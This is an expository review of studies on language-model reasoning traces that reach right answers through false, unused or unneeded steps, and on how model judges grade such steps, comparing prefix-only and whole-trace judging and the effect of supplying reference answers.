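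Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each write a numbered solution to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 had a right answer and no false step, and 24 had a right answer and at least one false step. Those 24 were about one in six of the solutions with right answers. Yeadon and colleagues needed such cases to test model judges, and they sorted them by the role the false step played. The last two examples in the table assume that the question asks only whether the baker makes a profit.

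| Where the false step was | Solutions | A similar fault in the baker's trace |
|---|---|---|
| In a branch that the model dropped, or in a claim that it later repaired | 8 | "The baker sells 34 rolls. No, 36." |
| In a side claim | 7 | "36 rolls is exactly two dozen." |
| In a calculation, but the answer was the same either way | 7 | "The baker sells 34 rolls and makes 53 dollars, so yes." |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 | "The baker sells more than half the rolls, so yes." |

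These labels are less certain than they may look from the counts. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two models debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements, including 16 of the 24 cases here. The annotation also used the reference answers, which may have made it easier to miss subtle errors in solutions with right answers.

### Errors that the answer survives

Two errors can cancel by accident, as in the baker's trace that gets 32 rolls and then 72 dollars. This should seldom happen, because the second error has to be exactly the right size. An error is much less likely to change the answer when the question is coarse. One of the physics questions asked how many solutions of an equation lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that the nonzero solutions come in identical pairs. The two relevant solutions actually differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are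 below 14, so the count was right.

The form of a calculation can also keep an error from changing the answer. In another physics solution, a model put the same wrong factor into two separate sums, but the final formula squared the factor, which made it 1.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures how errors survive in problems that a program can check. The problems come from iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school questions about quantities that depend on one another. For example, the number of organs in a salt marsh depends on how many manatees live there and how many organs each manatee has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The generator records what each quantity depends on, so a program can check that every step uses the right earlier quantities and calculates correctly.

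The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch, using only correct traces with no unneeded steps for problems of up to 15 operations. On 15-operation problems, 0.5% of the model's right answers had an invalid trace. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, where the model answered 58.0% of the problems correctly. Training for twice as long made little difference.

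At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. The program couldn't parse 352 of these traces, in some cases because they used a symbol they had never defined. In another 377, the trace looked fine on its own but a step used the wrong quantity:

| How the answer survived | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or gave the same result | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
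| The wrong value fed into the answer, which still came out right | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

To illustrate the most common case, suppose the baker also has 36 eggs and the trace multiplies the number of eggs by 2 dollars. The result is 72, and every number after it is correct. A grader who checks only the arithmetic will pass the step, but one who checks whether it is grounded in the question will fail it. In one of the 20 traces in the third row, a wrong total made a second quantity wrong by the same amount. The answer depended only on the difference between them, so the errors cancelled.

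A wrong step is more likely to leave the final answer correct in these problems than in ordinary arithmetic. With only 23 possible values, two quantities are often equal by chance, and zeros are so common that 14–16% of the problems have 0 as their answer. The 31.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of mathematics. The increase with length is more likely to apply elsewhere, because the rate of false steps in right-answer solutions also rose with difficulty in the problems Zheng and colleagues studied.

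### Errors in branches that the model drops

In the long traces of current reasoning models, a false step in an abandoned attempt may not affect the final argument. In one of the physics solutions, the model wrote that a matrix had rank 1. Several steps later it worked out the rank correctly, and its final derivation didn't use the false claim.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell whether the final answer depends on a given step. It turns the trace into a graph whose nodes are sentences or parts of sentences. Each node has one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning, assumption, reflection or conclusion. Arrows run from earlier nodes to later ones, and each has one of 14 labels, including "infer" (from a premise to its result), "verify", "backtrack" and "attack" (from a claim to a step that contradicts or corrects it).

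Suppose the baker's trace contains these four steps:

1. Three quarters of 48 is 34.
2. Wait, a quarter of 48 is 12, so three quarters is 36.
3. 36 rolls at 2 dollars each bring in 72 dollars.
4. 72 − 15 = 57, so the profit is 57 dollars.

An "attack" arrow runs from step 1 to step 2, and "infer" arrows run from step 2 to step 3 and from step 3 to step 4. The error is *unused* because no chain of inference leads from the false step to the answer. When such a chain exists, the error is *neglected* if the answer is right and *faithful* if the answer is wrong.

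Lee and colleagues drew 31 graphs by hand and used Gemini models to draw 1,260 more. Another Gemini model judged whether each reasoning step was correct, given the steps linked to it. For three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, 79.6% of the errors were unused, 6.0% were neglected and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. These figures are averages over the six combinations of model and test, across which the unused share ranged from 63.9% to 89.3%. The unused share was much lower for Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't write long exploratory traces, at 33.7% in mathematics and 39.0% in science.

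The main result seems fairly robust. The researchers read 30 of the unused errors and found that three were misclassified because the graph was missing an arrow. In 12 cases the model had changed its strategy, in ten it had corrected itself, and in three it had rejected the assumption behind the step. The last two were irrelevant facts. For DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, graphs drawn by GPT-5.1 gave almost the same unused share as Gemini's (89.7% against 89.3%). The split among the remaining errors was less stable, with the share leading to a wrong answer falling from 7.0% with Gemini to 1.1% with GPT-5.1. The error labels are also imperfect. People who checked 153 errors flagged by the judge thought 30 were not errors.

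The 79.6% figure isn't the share of errors that leave the answer right, because a trace with an unused error can end in a wrong answer for some other reason. The result still explains why a solution-level label works poorly for long traces, since it fails many traces whose final argument is sound. The model's corrections may even count in its favor. Where a later step explicitly corrected an earlier one, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrections as correct.

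"Unused" describes a step's role in the written argument, not in the computation behind it, so a dropped branch may still have influenced what the model tried next. Lee and colleagues compared their arrows with a measure from Bogdan and colleagues, which blocks the model's attention to one step and records the effect on later steps. This measure predicted the arrows no better than linking each step to the steps just before it.

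### Side remarks and unneeded steps

A false side remark is neither valid nor relevant, but it doesn't affect the answer. One physics question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it had passed through a slab. The model's solution described the wave as having a single fixed wavelength, which gets the phase wrong but not the amplitude. The error would mislead only a reader who went on to use that description.

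True but unneeded steps are harder to count because most studies don't treat them as errors. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to mark an irrelevant statement as an error only if it was false. Unneeded steps can be counted in iGSM problems, because the generator determines exactly which quantities each question requires. The model that Puduppully and colleagues trained almost never calculated anything extra. Earlier researchers had taken this behavior as evidence that such models plan their solutions, but a model could do the same without planning, just by calculating toward the end of the chain of dependencies, because every training problem had asked about the quantity at the end.

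The researchers therefore kept the text of each problem but changed the question to ask about another quantity, such as only how many rolls the baker sells. On problems with 20 operations, the share of traces with right answers that included an unneeded calculation rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more distracting information. Most of the unneeded calculations were steps toward answering the original question. The model's steps had been relevant partly because the questions always had the same form.

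Unneeded steps also didn't reliably coincide with wrong answers. Another model, trained on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, did worse than the first model on 15-operation problems (86.5% against 98.8%) but better on 23-operation problems (68.7% against 58.0%). Repeated runs of the standard training differed by about ten points on the longer problems, so this advantage may be noise. Even so, the results don't suggest that irrelevant steps do more harm as problems get longer.

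### Answers that don't come from the steps

A model may also produce the right answer without deriving it. Lee and Hockenmaier call this shortcut reasoning, where the written steps are invalid and the model guesses the answer directly from the question. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, describes a model asked for 15% of 80. The trace multiplies 80 by 0.2 and reports the product as 12. The product should be 16, but 12 is the right answer to the question. It is more likely that the model already had 12 as its answer and wrote the calculation to fit than that it made two errors that happened to cancel.

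In the iGSM experiments, a model trained to give only the answer, without steps, solved every problem of up to four operations, 58% of those with ten, and 25% of those with fifteen, where always answering 0 would score about 15%. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems showed a similar decline. A right answer to a short problem is therefore poor evidence that the steps produced it. The steps matter more on long problems, but right answers to those problems also come with invalid traces more often.

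Counting tasks show this more directly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined traces from models that had to count the items in a sequence. Of the 80 right answers on sequences beyond the models' usual counting capacity, 30 came with a trace that contained no actual counting. In some traces, the model merely confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began. In 434 of 697 traces with wrong answers, a reader also couldn't derive the reported number from the text.

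The format of a question affects how easily a guess succeeds. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found that 23.3% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors in science questions contributed to an answer that was still right, compared with 3.6% in competition mathematics. They attribute such differences to the science test's multiple-choice format. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions for this reason, but a model may still have memorized an answer from its training data. It can then write a weak argument for that answer, and the trace will look the same as one that ends in a lucky guess.

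### Good steps with a wrong answer

Relevant and coherent steps can also lead to a wrong answer if one contains an arithmetic error. Suppose the baker's trace gets 36 rolls and 72 dollars, then ends with "72 − 15 = 67". A grader could reasonably pass all three steps for relevance and coherence, because each addresses a necessary part of the problem and uses what came before.

The iGSM checker passes some solutions of this kind because it tests whether each step uses the right quantities and does its arithmetic correctly, but not whether it combines the quantities correctly. The task in one problem was to find the total number of bones in an enclosure with several kinds of animal. The model's last step used all the right numbers but multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. On problems with 23 operations,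 109 of the 1,735 solutions that passed the checker ended in a wrong answer.

Do and colleagues found that, among the flawed solutions in their grade-school benchmark, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer, against 24% of the rest. Isolated slips may also explain this gap, because they leave the rest of the solution intact and the answer can still be right, whereas an irrelevant or incoherent step tends to lead to further errors in the steps after it.

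That comparison uses only about 50 solutions. If the two groups were equal in size, the percentages would correspond to 13 and 6 right answers out of 25. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The competition benchmark can't be used to test this again, because all its solutions have the right answer.

Even a firm result would be only a correlation. Easier problems probably lead to both better-connected solutions and more right answers. A solution with one invalid step is also more likely than one with four to pass on relevance and coherence and to reach the right answer, even if those two qualities have no effect on the answer. Comparing solutions to the same problem with the same number of invalid steps would control for both factors, but would need far more than 50 solutions.

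In the benchmark's wrong-answer solutions, steps scored higher on average for relevance and coherence than for correctness, but the scores varied widely. Do and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of solutions that are sound until a late mistake and solutions that go wrong much earlier. A final-answer check gives both the same mark. Perhaps the clearest practical use for separate step grades is to distinguish the two for someone deciding whether to fix one line or start again.

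### Training on right answers alone

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward usually credits every step of a right-answer trace equally. The baker's trace with two canceling errors gets full reward, and training strengthens its false steps along with its true one. To study how this kind of training affects the steps, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school problems with a reward based on the final answer. They then used GPT-4o to check solutions from before and after training for four kinds of error: a false premise, a wrong rule, a miscalculation, and an answer in the wrong format.

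They call a trace coherent if its answer is right and GPT-4o finds none of these errors. Since a single miscalculation makes a trace incoherent, this definition is closer to step validity than to the other definitions of coherence. They reserve "validity" for a logically sound derivation, which they could not practically check at scale.

On problems that the model solved both before and after training, a larger share of its traces were coherent after training, up to 96%. On problems that it solved only after training, about 85% of its new traces were coherent, compared with none before. This second comparison is less fair because, by definition, a trace with a wrong answer can't count as coherent.

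That improvement is hard to interpret. GPT-4o's error labels matched human labels on only 57.8% of a test set, and it was instructed not to flag an error when in doubt. Some of the gain could also come from the model learning to put its answer in the required box. The experiment also doesn't support the paper's suggestion that training can improve coherence without producing correct solutions, because the measure gives no credit to traces with wrong answers. The paper is right in its main caution that fewer detected errors after training do not establish that the solutions are valid. They don't establish that the steps are relevant either, because GPT-4o's instructions included an example that accepted an unneeded calculation.

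### Why the published rates differ

Estimates of how many right answers have flawed steps range from under 1% to over 60%. The table compares four of them.

| Study | Problems | What counts as flawed | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Grade-school (GSM8K) | Experts find an error or a missing necessary justification | 3.5% |
| | Competition (MATH) | Same | 18.8% |
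| | Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | Same | 32.2% |
| | Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | Same | 51.8% |
| Advani | Grade-school (GSM8K) | Model judges give the steps an average score below 0.8 | 44–63% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Expert-level physics | Annotators find a false statement | 15.6% |
| Puduppully and colleagues | Artificial grade-school | A program finds a fault in the trace | 0.5–31.6% |

Problem difficulty explains much of the variation within a study. The olympiad figure of 51.8% comes from 2024, when Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models. All the models had higher rates on harder problems, and none had a notably higher rate than the others. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, since current models are much stronger. It also covers only solutions on which three experts agreed. If the first three disagreed, the researchers added up to two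 more, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts gave the same verdict. Experts probably disagree more often about subtle errors, so the true rate may have been different.

The gap between 3.5% and 44–63% probably arose because Advani's model judges took marks off for steps that the experts would have accepted, though without human labels for the same traces one can't be sure. Both figures are for GSM8K, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The models differed, but all of Advani's had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Zheng and colleagues also used some of about that size. Advani's threshold was also more lenient. The judges gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0, so a five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages 0.8 and passes, whereas Zheng and colleagues would have counted it as flawed. If the model judges had marked steps as the experts did, Advani's rate should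 have been lower than Zheng and colleagues'.

The studies also differ on whether a gap in the reasoning counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification if it affected the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count an omitted proof or an unsupported but plausible claim unless the claim was false. A solution that states a true lemma without proving it could fail under the first rule and pass under the second. The drop from 51.8% on olympiad problems in 2024 to 15.6% on physics in 2026 therefore doesn't measure progress.

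Most of these rates also give a trivial slip the same weight as a broken argument. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues had their panel of models rate the severity of each defect in traces from Nemotron 3 Super on the 2026 AIME. Right-answer traces averaged 0.99 defects, of which the panel considered 0.17 fatal. Wrong-answer traces averaged 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal. Defects overall were about five times as common in wrong-answer traces, and fatal ones about 14 times, so a grade that accounts for severity tracks the correctness of the answer more closely than a plain count does.

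In the physics solutions, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning depends heavily on what counts as a flaw, even with the same models, questions and annotators. If every false statement counts, 24 of the 154 right answers are flawed, or 15.6%. The share falls to 10.4% if errors don't count when the model later corrects them or drops that line of reasoning, and to 1.3% if only a failure in the argument for the answer counts.

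## What the judge should be shown

Knowing how a solution ends, or what the correct answer is, may change how a grader reads its early steps. Anyone setting up a model judge therefore has to decide whether to show it only the question and the steps so far, the whole trace, or the trace and the correct answer. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they are grading different qualities.

### Prefix-only judging

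Do and colleagues use the narrowest view. Their method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), grades step *s*ₖ on a quality *a*, such as relevance or coherence, from the question *Q* and the earlier steps alone:

Evalₐ(*s*ₖ | *Q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₖ₋₁)

For the baker's trace, the judge first sees the question and step 1 and decides whether step 1 is relevant. It then sees the question and the first two steps and decides whether step 2 is relevant, and so on. It grades coherence separately, so a three-step trace takes six judgments.

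They give two reasons for this rule. A model writes its trace in order, so a judge who grades in order uses only what the model had written at each point. Hiding the later steps also prevents hindsight bias, where a judge who knows how the solution continues finds an early leap better justified than it was.

A short proof that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6, for any whole number *n*, shows both the benefit and the cost:

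1. Of any three consecutive whole numbers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even.
2. So *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6.
3. This is because *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1).

Step 2 is a leap, because nothing before it connects *n*³ − *n* with three consecutive numbers. A prefix-only judge should mark it incoherent. A judge shown the whole trace may pass step 2 because step 3 supplies the connection, even though it comes too late.

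Hiding step 3 doesn't guarantee the stricter verdict, though, because a strong judge may factor *n*³ − *n* itself and pass step 2 anyway. The rule can't remove the judge's own knowledge, so it should make less difference to stronger judges.

### Steps whose purpose appears later

A prefix-only judge may not see why step 1 is relevant, because the question is about *n*³ − *n* and step 1 is about three consecutive numbers. Step 3 makes it clear that step 1 is the main idea of the proof. Many lemmas are like this, and the judge may mark them irrelevant because they haven't been used yet.

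*Motivated proofs* (2020), a study of mathematical writing, distinguishes where the idea for a step came from and what purpose the step serves in the proof. When the idea comes entirely from what is already on the page, a reader can understand why someone would write the step, even though its purpose may become clear only later.

The definitions of the qualities support this too. Coherence depends on the earlier steps, while utility, as Lee and Hockenmaier define it, may depend on what follows. Relevance may also depend on what follows, because a judge that sees only the prefix can only estimate whether the solution will need the step.

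Hindsight can also count against a step. A sensible first attempt that fails looks relevant to a judge shown only the prefix, but like a detour to one shown the whole trace.

Researchers have made different choices about how much of the solution to show the judge. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), the judge sees every step and must say whether the solution uses a given step to reach the answer or replaces it with another approach. The judge couldn't answer that from the prefix alone. *ChainPrune* (2026), which looks for redundant steps, shows the judge up to three steps before and three after. With that window, the judge can miss that a step repeats something from much earlier in a long trace.

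*Time to REFLECT* (2026), on judging research agents, rates a step's relevance using the prefix, and rates coherence over the whole trace. Its relevance score partly measures whether the step follows logically from the prefix, which Do and colleagues would call coherence, so the setup is less of a reversal of what the definitions suggest than it may appear.

### Prefix-only and whole-trace scores

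Do and colleagues compared the two views using seven judges. For the whole-trace condition, they gave the judge the complete solution, using a common protocol with eight samples. The table gives average macro-F1 against the human labels, with the whole-trace score first and the prefix-only score second. The small judges have up to 8 billion parameters, and the four large ones include GPT-4o.

| Quality | Grade-school, small judges | Grade-school, large judges | Competition, small judges | Competition, large judges |
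|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.568 → 0.622 | 0.708 → 0.727 | 0.559 → 0.625 | 0.699 → 0.701 |
| Coherence | 0.578 → 0.623 | 0.746 → 0.759 | 0.555 → 0.631 | 0.689 → 0.693 |
| Correctness | 0.514 → 0.643 | 0.708 → 0.788 | 0.536 → 0.691 | 0.797 → 0.814 |

The gain is mostly in correctness and for small judges. For large judges on competition problems, relevance and coherence hardly change. GPT-4o went from 0.704 to 0.711 on relevance and from 0.695 to 0.696 on coherence, while Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.700 to 0.681 on coherence. With only 100 solutions in the benchmark, differences this small could easily be noise.

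The gains in correctness are the largest but also the hardest to trust. On competition problems, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 0.840 and a macro-F1 of 0.823 when shown the whole trace, and 0.959 and 0.806 when shown the prefix. The prefix scores are possible only if fewer than about 8% of the steps were bad. But with so few bad steps, a judge with an accuracy of 0.840 couldn't have a macro-F1 above about 0.70. The two conditions must have used different correctness labels, perhaps because they treated the steps after the first error differently. The relevance and coherence scores don't have this mismatch.

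The conditions also differ in how the judge grades, not only in what it can see. In one, it grades a single step at a time, and in the other, it produces eight sampled evaluations of the whole trace. Do and colleagues think small judges gain most because information from later steps misleads them more. But a small model may instead lose track when it has to grade a whole solution at once. Asking the judge about one step at a time in both conditions, and changing only whether it sees the later steps, would separate these explanations.

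An older experiment suggests that the form of the task matters a lot. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had models find the first mistake in traces for tasks such as sorting words. GPT-4 was right 39.8% of the time when it saw the whole trace and named the location, and 52.9% of the time when it answered yes or no for each step after seeing the trace up to that step. When it had to write out its reasoning before each yes or no, the figure fell to 43.4%, although it saw the same text.

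### Later steps as evidence of an error

Whether a step is true, or follows from the earlier ones, doesn't depend on what comes after it, so a perfect judge of validity would never need the later steps. But they might help an imperfect judge notice errors. If the baker's trace had 64 as three quarters of 48, a careless judge could miss the mistake but would probably notice something was wrong when a later step had −16 rolls left over.

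Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, combined two scores for each step. A forward scorer sees the step and the ones before it, and a backward scorer sees the step and the ones after it:

*r*ₖ = σₖ × forwardₖ + (1 − σₖ) × backwardₖ

The weight σₖ is learned, and it tends to favor the backward score early in the trace and the forward score later on. In tests, the method chose among 8 to 128 solutions to each problem. Over 12 settings with a small Qwen model as the scorer, the forward scorer alone chose a solution with the right answer 46.9% of the time on average, the backward scorer 46.3% and the combination 50.9%. Averaging two forward scorers gave 47.7%, so the extra computation doesn't account for most of the gain.

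This shows that the later steps help a small scorer pick solutions with correct answers. It is weaker evidence about step quality, because the later steps include the final answer, which the backward scorer can compare directly with the question.

Their main example is also less convincing than it looks. The task is to find a formula for a sequence that starts at 1, where each term is twice the previous one plus 1. Step 1 correctly lists 1, 3, 7 and 15. Step 2 then guesses that the *n*th term is 2*n* − 1. The forward scorer gives this guess a perfect 1.00, while the backward scorer gives it 0.29. Zhang and colleagues attribute the forward scorer's mistake to not seeing the later steps. But the prefix was enough to reject step 2, because the guess makes the third term 5 and step 1 lists it as 7.

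*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses general models as judges instead of a trained scorer. The method checks whether the prefix supports a step and whether the step is a sound basis for the next one. If only the second check fails, the judge looks at that part of the trace more closely, then compares several candidates for the original error. The table shows results on 400 grade-school solutions from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of flawed traces in which the judge located the first error, and the second is the percentage of sound traces it accepted.

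| Judge | Whole trace | Forward only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 / 98.4 | 68.1 / 94.8 | 68.1 / 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 / 93.3 | 71.0 / 97.4 | 76.8 / 90.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7 / 79.3 | 79.7 / 95.3 | 80.7 / 95.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 / 94.3 | 68.6 / 93.3 | 70.5 / 92.7 |

For three of the four judges, the forward-only method did clearly better than a single reading of the whole trace, counting both figures. Looking in both directions added little, except for Qwen2.5-72B, which found more errors but also rejected more sound traces. On medical reasoning, the two-way method found 8 to 15 points more errors than the forward-only one but accepted fewer sound traces with every judge, so some of its gain may come from rejecting more traces in general.

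### Supplying the correct answer

Benchmarks usually come with correct answers, which can be given to the judge. Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of this on eight model judges, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, which looked for the first false step in the 237 physics solutions. Each judge saw the whole solution. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.637 with no answer supplied, 0.712 with the correct answer marked as unverified, and 0.796 with the correct answer marked as known to be correct.

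The improvement came largely from solutions with wrong answers, where comparing the final answer with the correct one is enough to reveal an error. The judges' recall on those solutions rose by 0.299 when they were given the correct answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, recall changed by −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to +0.030, so there is no evidence that the answer helped. A program that checked no reasoning and only flagged solutions whose final answer was wrong would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this dataset, higher than the judges' average.

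The judges did name the exact step more often, in 37.9% of flawed solutions compared with 26.1%. They also placed more of their flags after the true error, 34.7% compared with 20.9%. Working backward from the answer could explain this, though the experiment can't confirm it.

Yeadon and colleagues then left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the judges a wrong answer marked as correct. When this answer matched the solution's own wrong answer, the judges flagged far fewer flawed solutions than with no answer. They often failed to flag errors they had previously located exactly. When the supplied answer contradicted sound solutions, the judges flagged many more of them, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step in the middle rather than the conclusion. In the baker's case, a judge told that the profit is 60 dollars might report a nonexistent mistake in the multiplication.

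Stronger judges were no less likely to be misled. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it was shown no reference answer, but 19% when it was shown a wrong one that matched the solution's answer. Trusting an answer marked as correct is reasonable if such answers are reliable, but Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

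Other experiments have found similar deference. Earlier work by some of the same researchers, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), found that a deliberately false model solution led judges to mark correct physics work as wrong. Judges can defer even when they are able to check the facts. In one case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with database access confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows, but still gave the work a failing verdict after reading a false expert assessment.

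On factual questions, judges can fail in the opposite way, by ignoring the supplied answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often graded by its own stored knowledge. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges may defer to a supplied answer they can't easily check, as in frontier physics, and ignore one that contradicts an answer they are confident in.

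One compromise is to reveal the answer after the judge has committed to a verdict. When Yeadon and colleagues tested this, the judges named the exact faulty step in 41.8% of flawed solutions, the best result of any condition. But seeing the answer led them to withdraw some correct flags on solutions that contained a false step but reached the right answer.

A full reference solution carries a further risk, because a valid trace may take another route. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar problem outside mathematics. A reference answer helped judges on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision judges had gained from seeing the original article. The baker's profit has a single correct value, but the steps that lead to it are more like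 a summary, because more than one version can be valid.

### False alarms in long traces

Yeadon and colleagues also tried prefix-only judging on the physics solutions, showing the judge one more step each time and withholding the correct answer. A solution counted as flawed if the judge flagged any step. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 for judges who saw the whole solution without the answer. The judges named the exact step in 19.6% of flawed solutions, down from 26.1%.

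With any solution-level label, one false alarm is enough to fail a sound solution, so longer solutions are more likely to be wrongly failed. A judge that wrongly rejected 2% of good steps, independently each time, would flag 18% of sound 10-step solutions and 87% of sound 100-step traces. Tyen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On mistake-free traces for a bracket-matching task, averaging about 25 steps, GPT-4's accuracy was 98% when it judged the whole trace at once, 79% when it answered yes or no for each step, and 14% when it reasoned before each answer. On a task with about 5 steps per trace, the figures were 83%, 83% and 80%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so length may not be the only cause.

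An accurate judge can keep the problem small. In the physics test, Fable 5 wrongly flagged only about 3% of the sound solutions when judging step by step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly flagged about 82%, but it had flagged 92% when shown the whole solution, so the stepwise format doesn't explain its high error rate.

This accumulation may help explain why Do and colleagues found that prefix-only judging improved correctness scores while Yeadon and colleagues found a small loss. A false alarm makes the judge wrong about one step out of many in Do and colleagues' evaluation, but about the whole solution in Yeadon and colleagues'. A single false alarm also rules out a whole solution when Do and colleagues select training solutions in which every step passes.

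### Matching the view to the quality

The case for prefix-only judging, where the judge sees no later steps, is clearest for coherence. Coherence depends on what the earlier steps have established, so a later explanation shouldn't make up for a gap in the reasoning. This argument rests more on the definition of coherence than on the scores, which barely differ for strong judges whether or not they see the later steps.

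Relevance needs two separate judgments. A judge can decide from the prefix whether a step was reasonable to try, and from the whole trace whether the solution ended up using it. The answers will differ for an unexplained lemma and for a sensible attempt that fails, and a single yes or no doesn't show which question the judge answered. Someone choosing solutions for a textbook would care more about the second question, while someone deciding whether to let a model continue can answer only the first.

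In principle, a judge needs only the prefix to assess a step's validity, though a second reading with the later steps visible may catch errors missed in the first. It is safer to withhold the correct answer until the judge has recorded a verdict, especially if the purpose is to find bad reasoning behind right answers.

A judge needs the correct answer to assess a step's utility, because utility is about whether the step helps reach that answer. But showing judges more does not guarantee better judgments. When Du and colleagues gave judges the full trace and the correct answer, the judges still predicted the effects of steps poorly.

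## Why judges do worse on hard mathematics

The four larger judges that Do and colleagues tested agreed less with people about relevance and coherence on competition problems than on grade-school ones. The table gives macro-F1 for judges given only the question and the steps so far. Each cell lists the grade-school score first, then the competition score.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Correctness |
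|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 → 0.711 | 0.772 → 0.696 | 0.788 → 0.820 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.725 → 0.699 | 0.765 → 0.685 | 0.788 → 0.826 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.732 → 0.693 | 0.737 → 0.710 | 0.787 → 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.712 → 0.702 | 0.762 → 0.681 | 0.788 → 0.802 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.651 → 0.618 | 0.592 → 0.629 | 0.607 → 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.626 → 0.628 | 0.666 → 0.642 | 0.687 → 0.736 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.588 → 0.630 | 0.611 → 0.623 | 0.636 → 0.679 |

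On average, the larger judges lost 0.066 on coherence and 0.025 on relevance. The three small judges showed no consistent change on these qualities, and Phi-3.5-mini improved on both. All seven judges did better on correctness.

Accuracy and macro-F1 together determine the F1 for each label, so we can calculate GPT-4o's F1 on the bad steps alone. It fell from about 0.60 to 0.49 on incoherent steps and from 0.52 to 0.49 on irrelevant ones, but rose from 0.62 to 0.68 on false ones. GPT-4o therefore got worse mostly at judging coherence, and the change in relevance is small enough to be noise.

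Even the coherence result rests on few examples. Each set has 100 solutions, and GPT-4o's scores imply that it correctly flagged 7–8% of all steps as incoherent, or fewer than 40 steps per set if the average solution has five steps. The agreement among the four larger judges is also weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because they graded the same steps against the same labels and three of them are Qwen models.

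The two sets also differ in ways other than difficulty. Different people labeled them, and if the competition set's graders were less consistent, every judge's score on it would be lower. The correctness labels come from two earlier projects, each with its own rules. The competition set contains only solutions with correct final answers, so none of its false steps led to a wrong final answer. For these reasons, the rise in correctness scores doesn't show that errors are easier to find in harder mathematics. Hiding the later steps doesn't explain the drop in coherence scores, since GPT-4o's score fell by a similar amount when it had the whole trace.

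Do and colleagues conclude that judging nuanced qualities such as relevance and coherence in complex problems needs more work, but they did not test why the scores fell. Their judges are also old, as GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024.

### Current judges on shuffled and missing steps

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of current judges in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (they are a different team from the one behind *FACT-E*). They took sound solutions to grade-school and competition problems and made 1,001 flawed versions that kept the right answer. Some versions had their steps in a random order, some lacked an essential step, and some replaced the argument with a circular one. For the rest, they removed a necessary fact from the question, so that the solution relied on a premise the question no longer gave.

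Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and a model counted as detecting the flaw if it gave a flawed solution less than 3. The instructions included a shuffled solution as an example of work that deserves only 1. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems and gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions. But Claude Fable 5, the best judge, detected only 83.4% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 78.9%, GPT-5 51.6% and OpenAI's o1 25.2%. The models usually detected circular arguments, but many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

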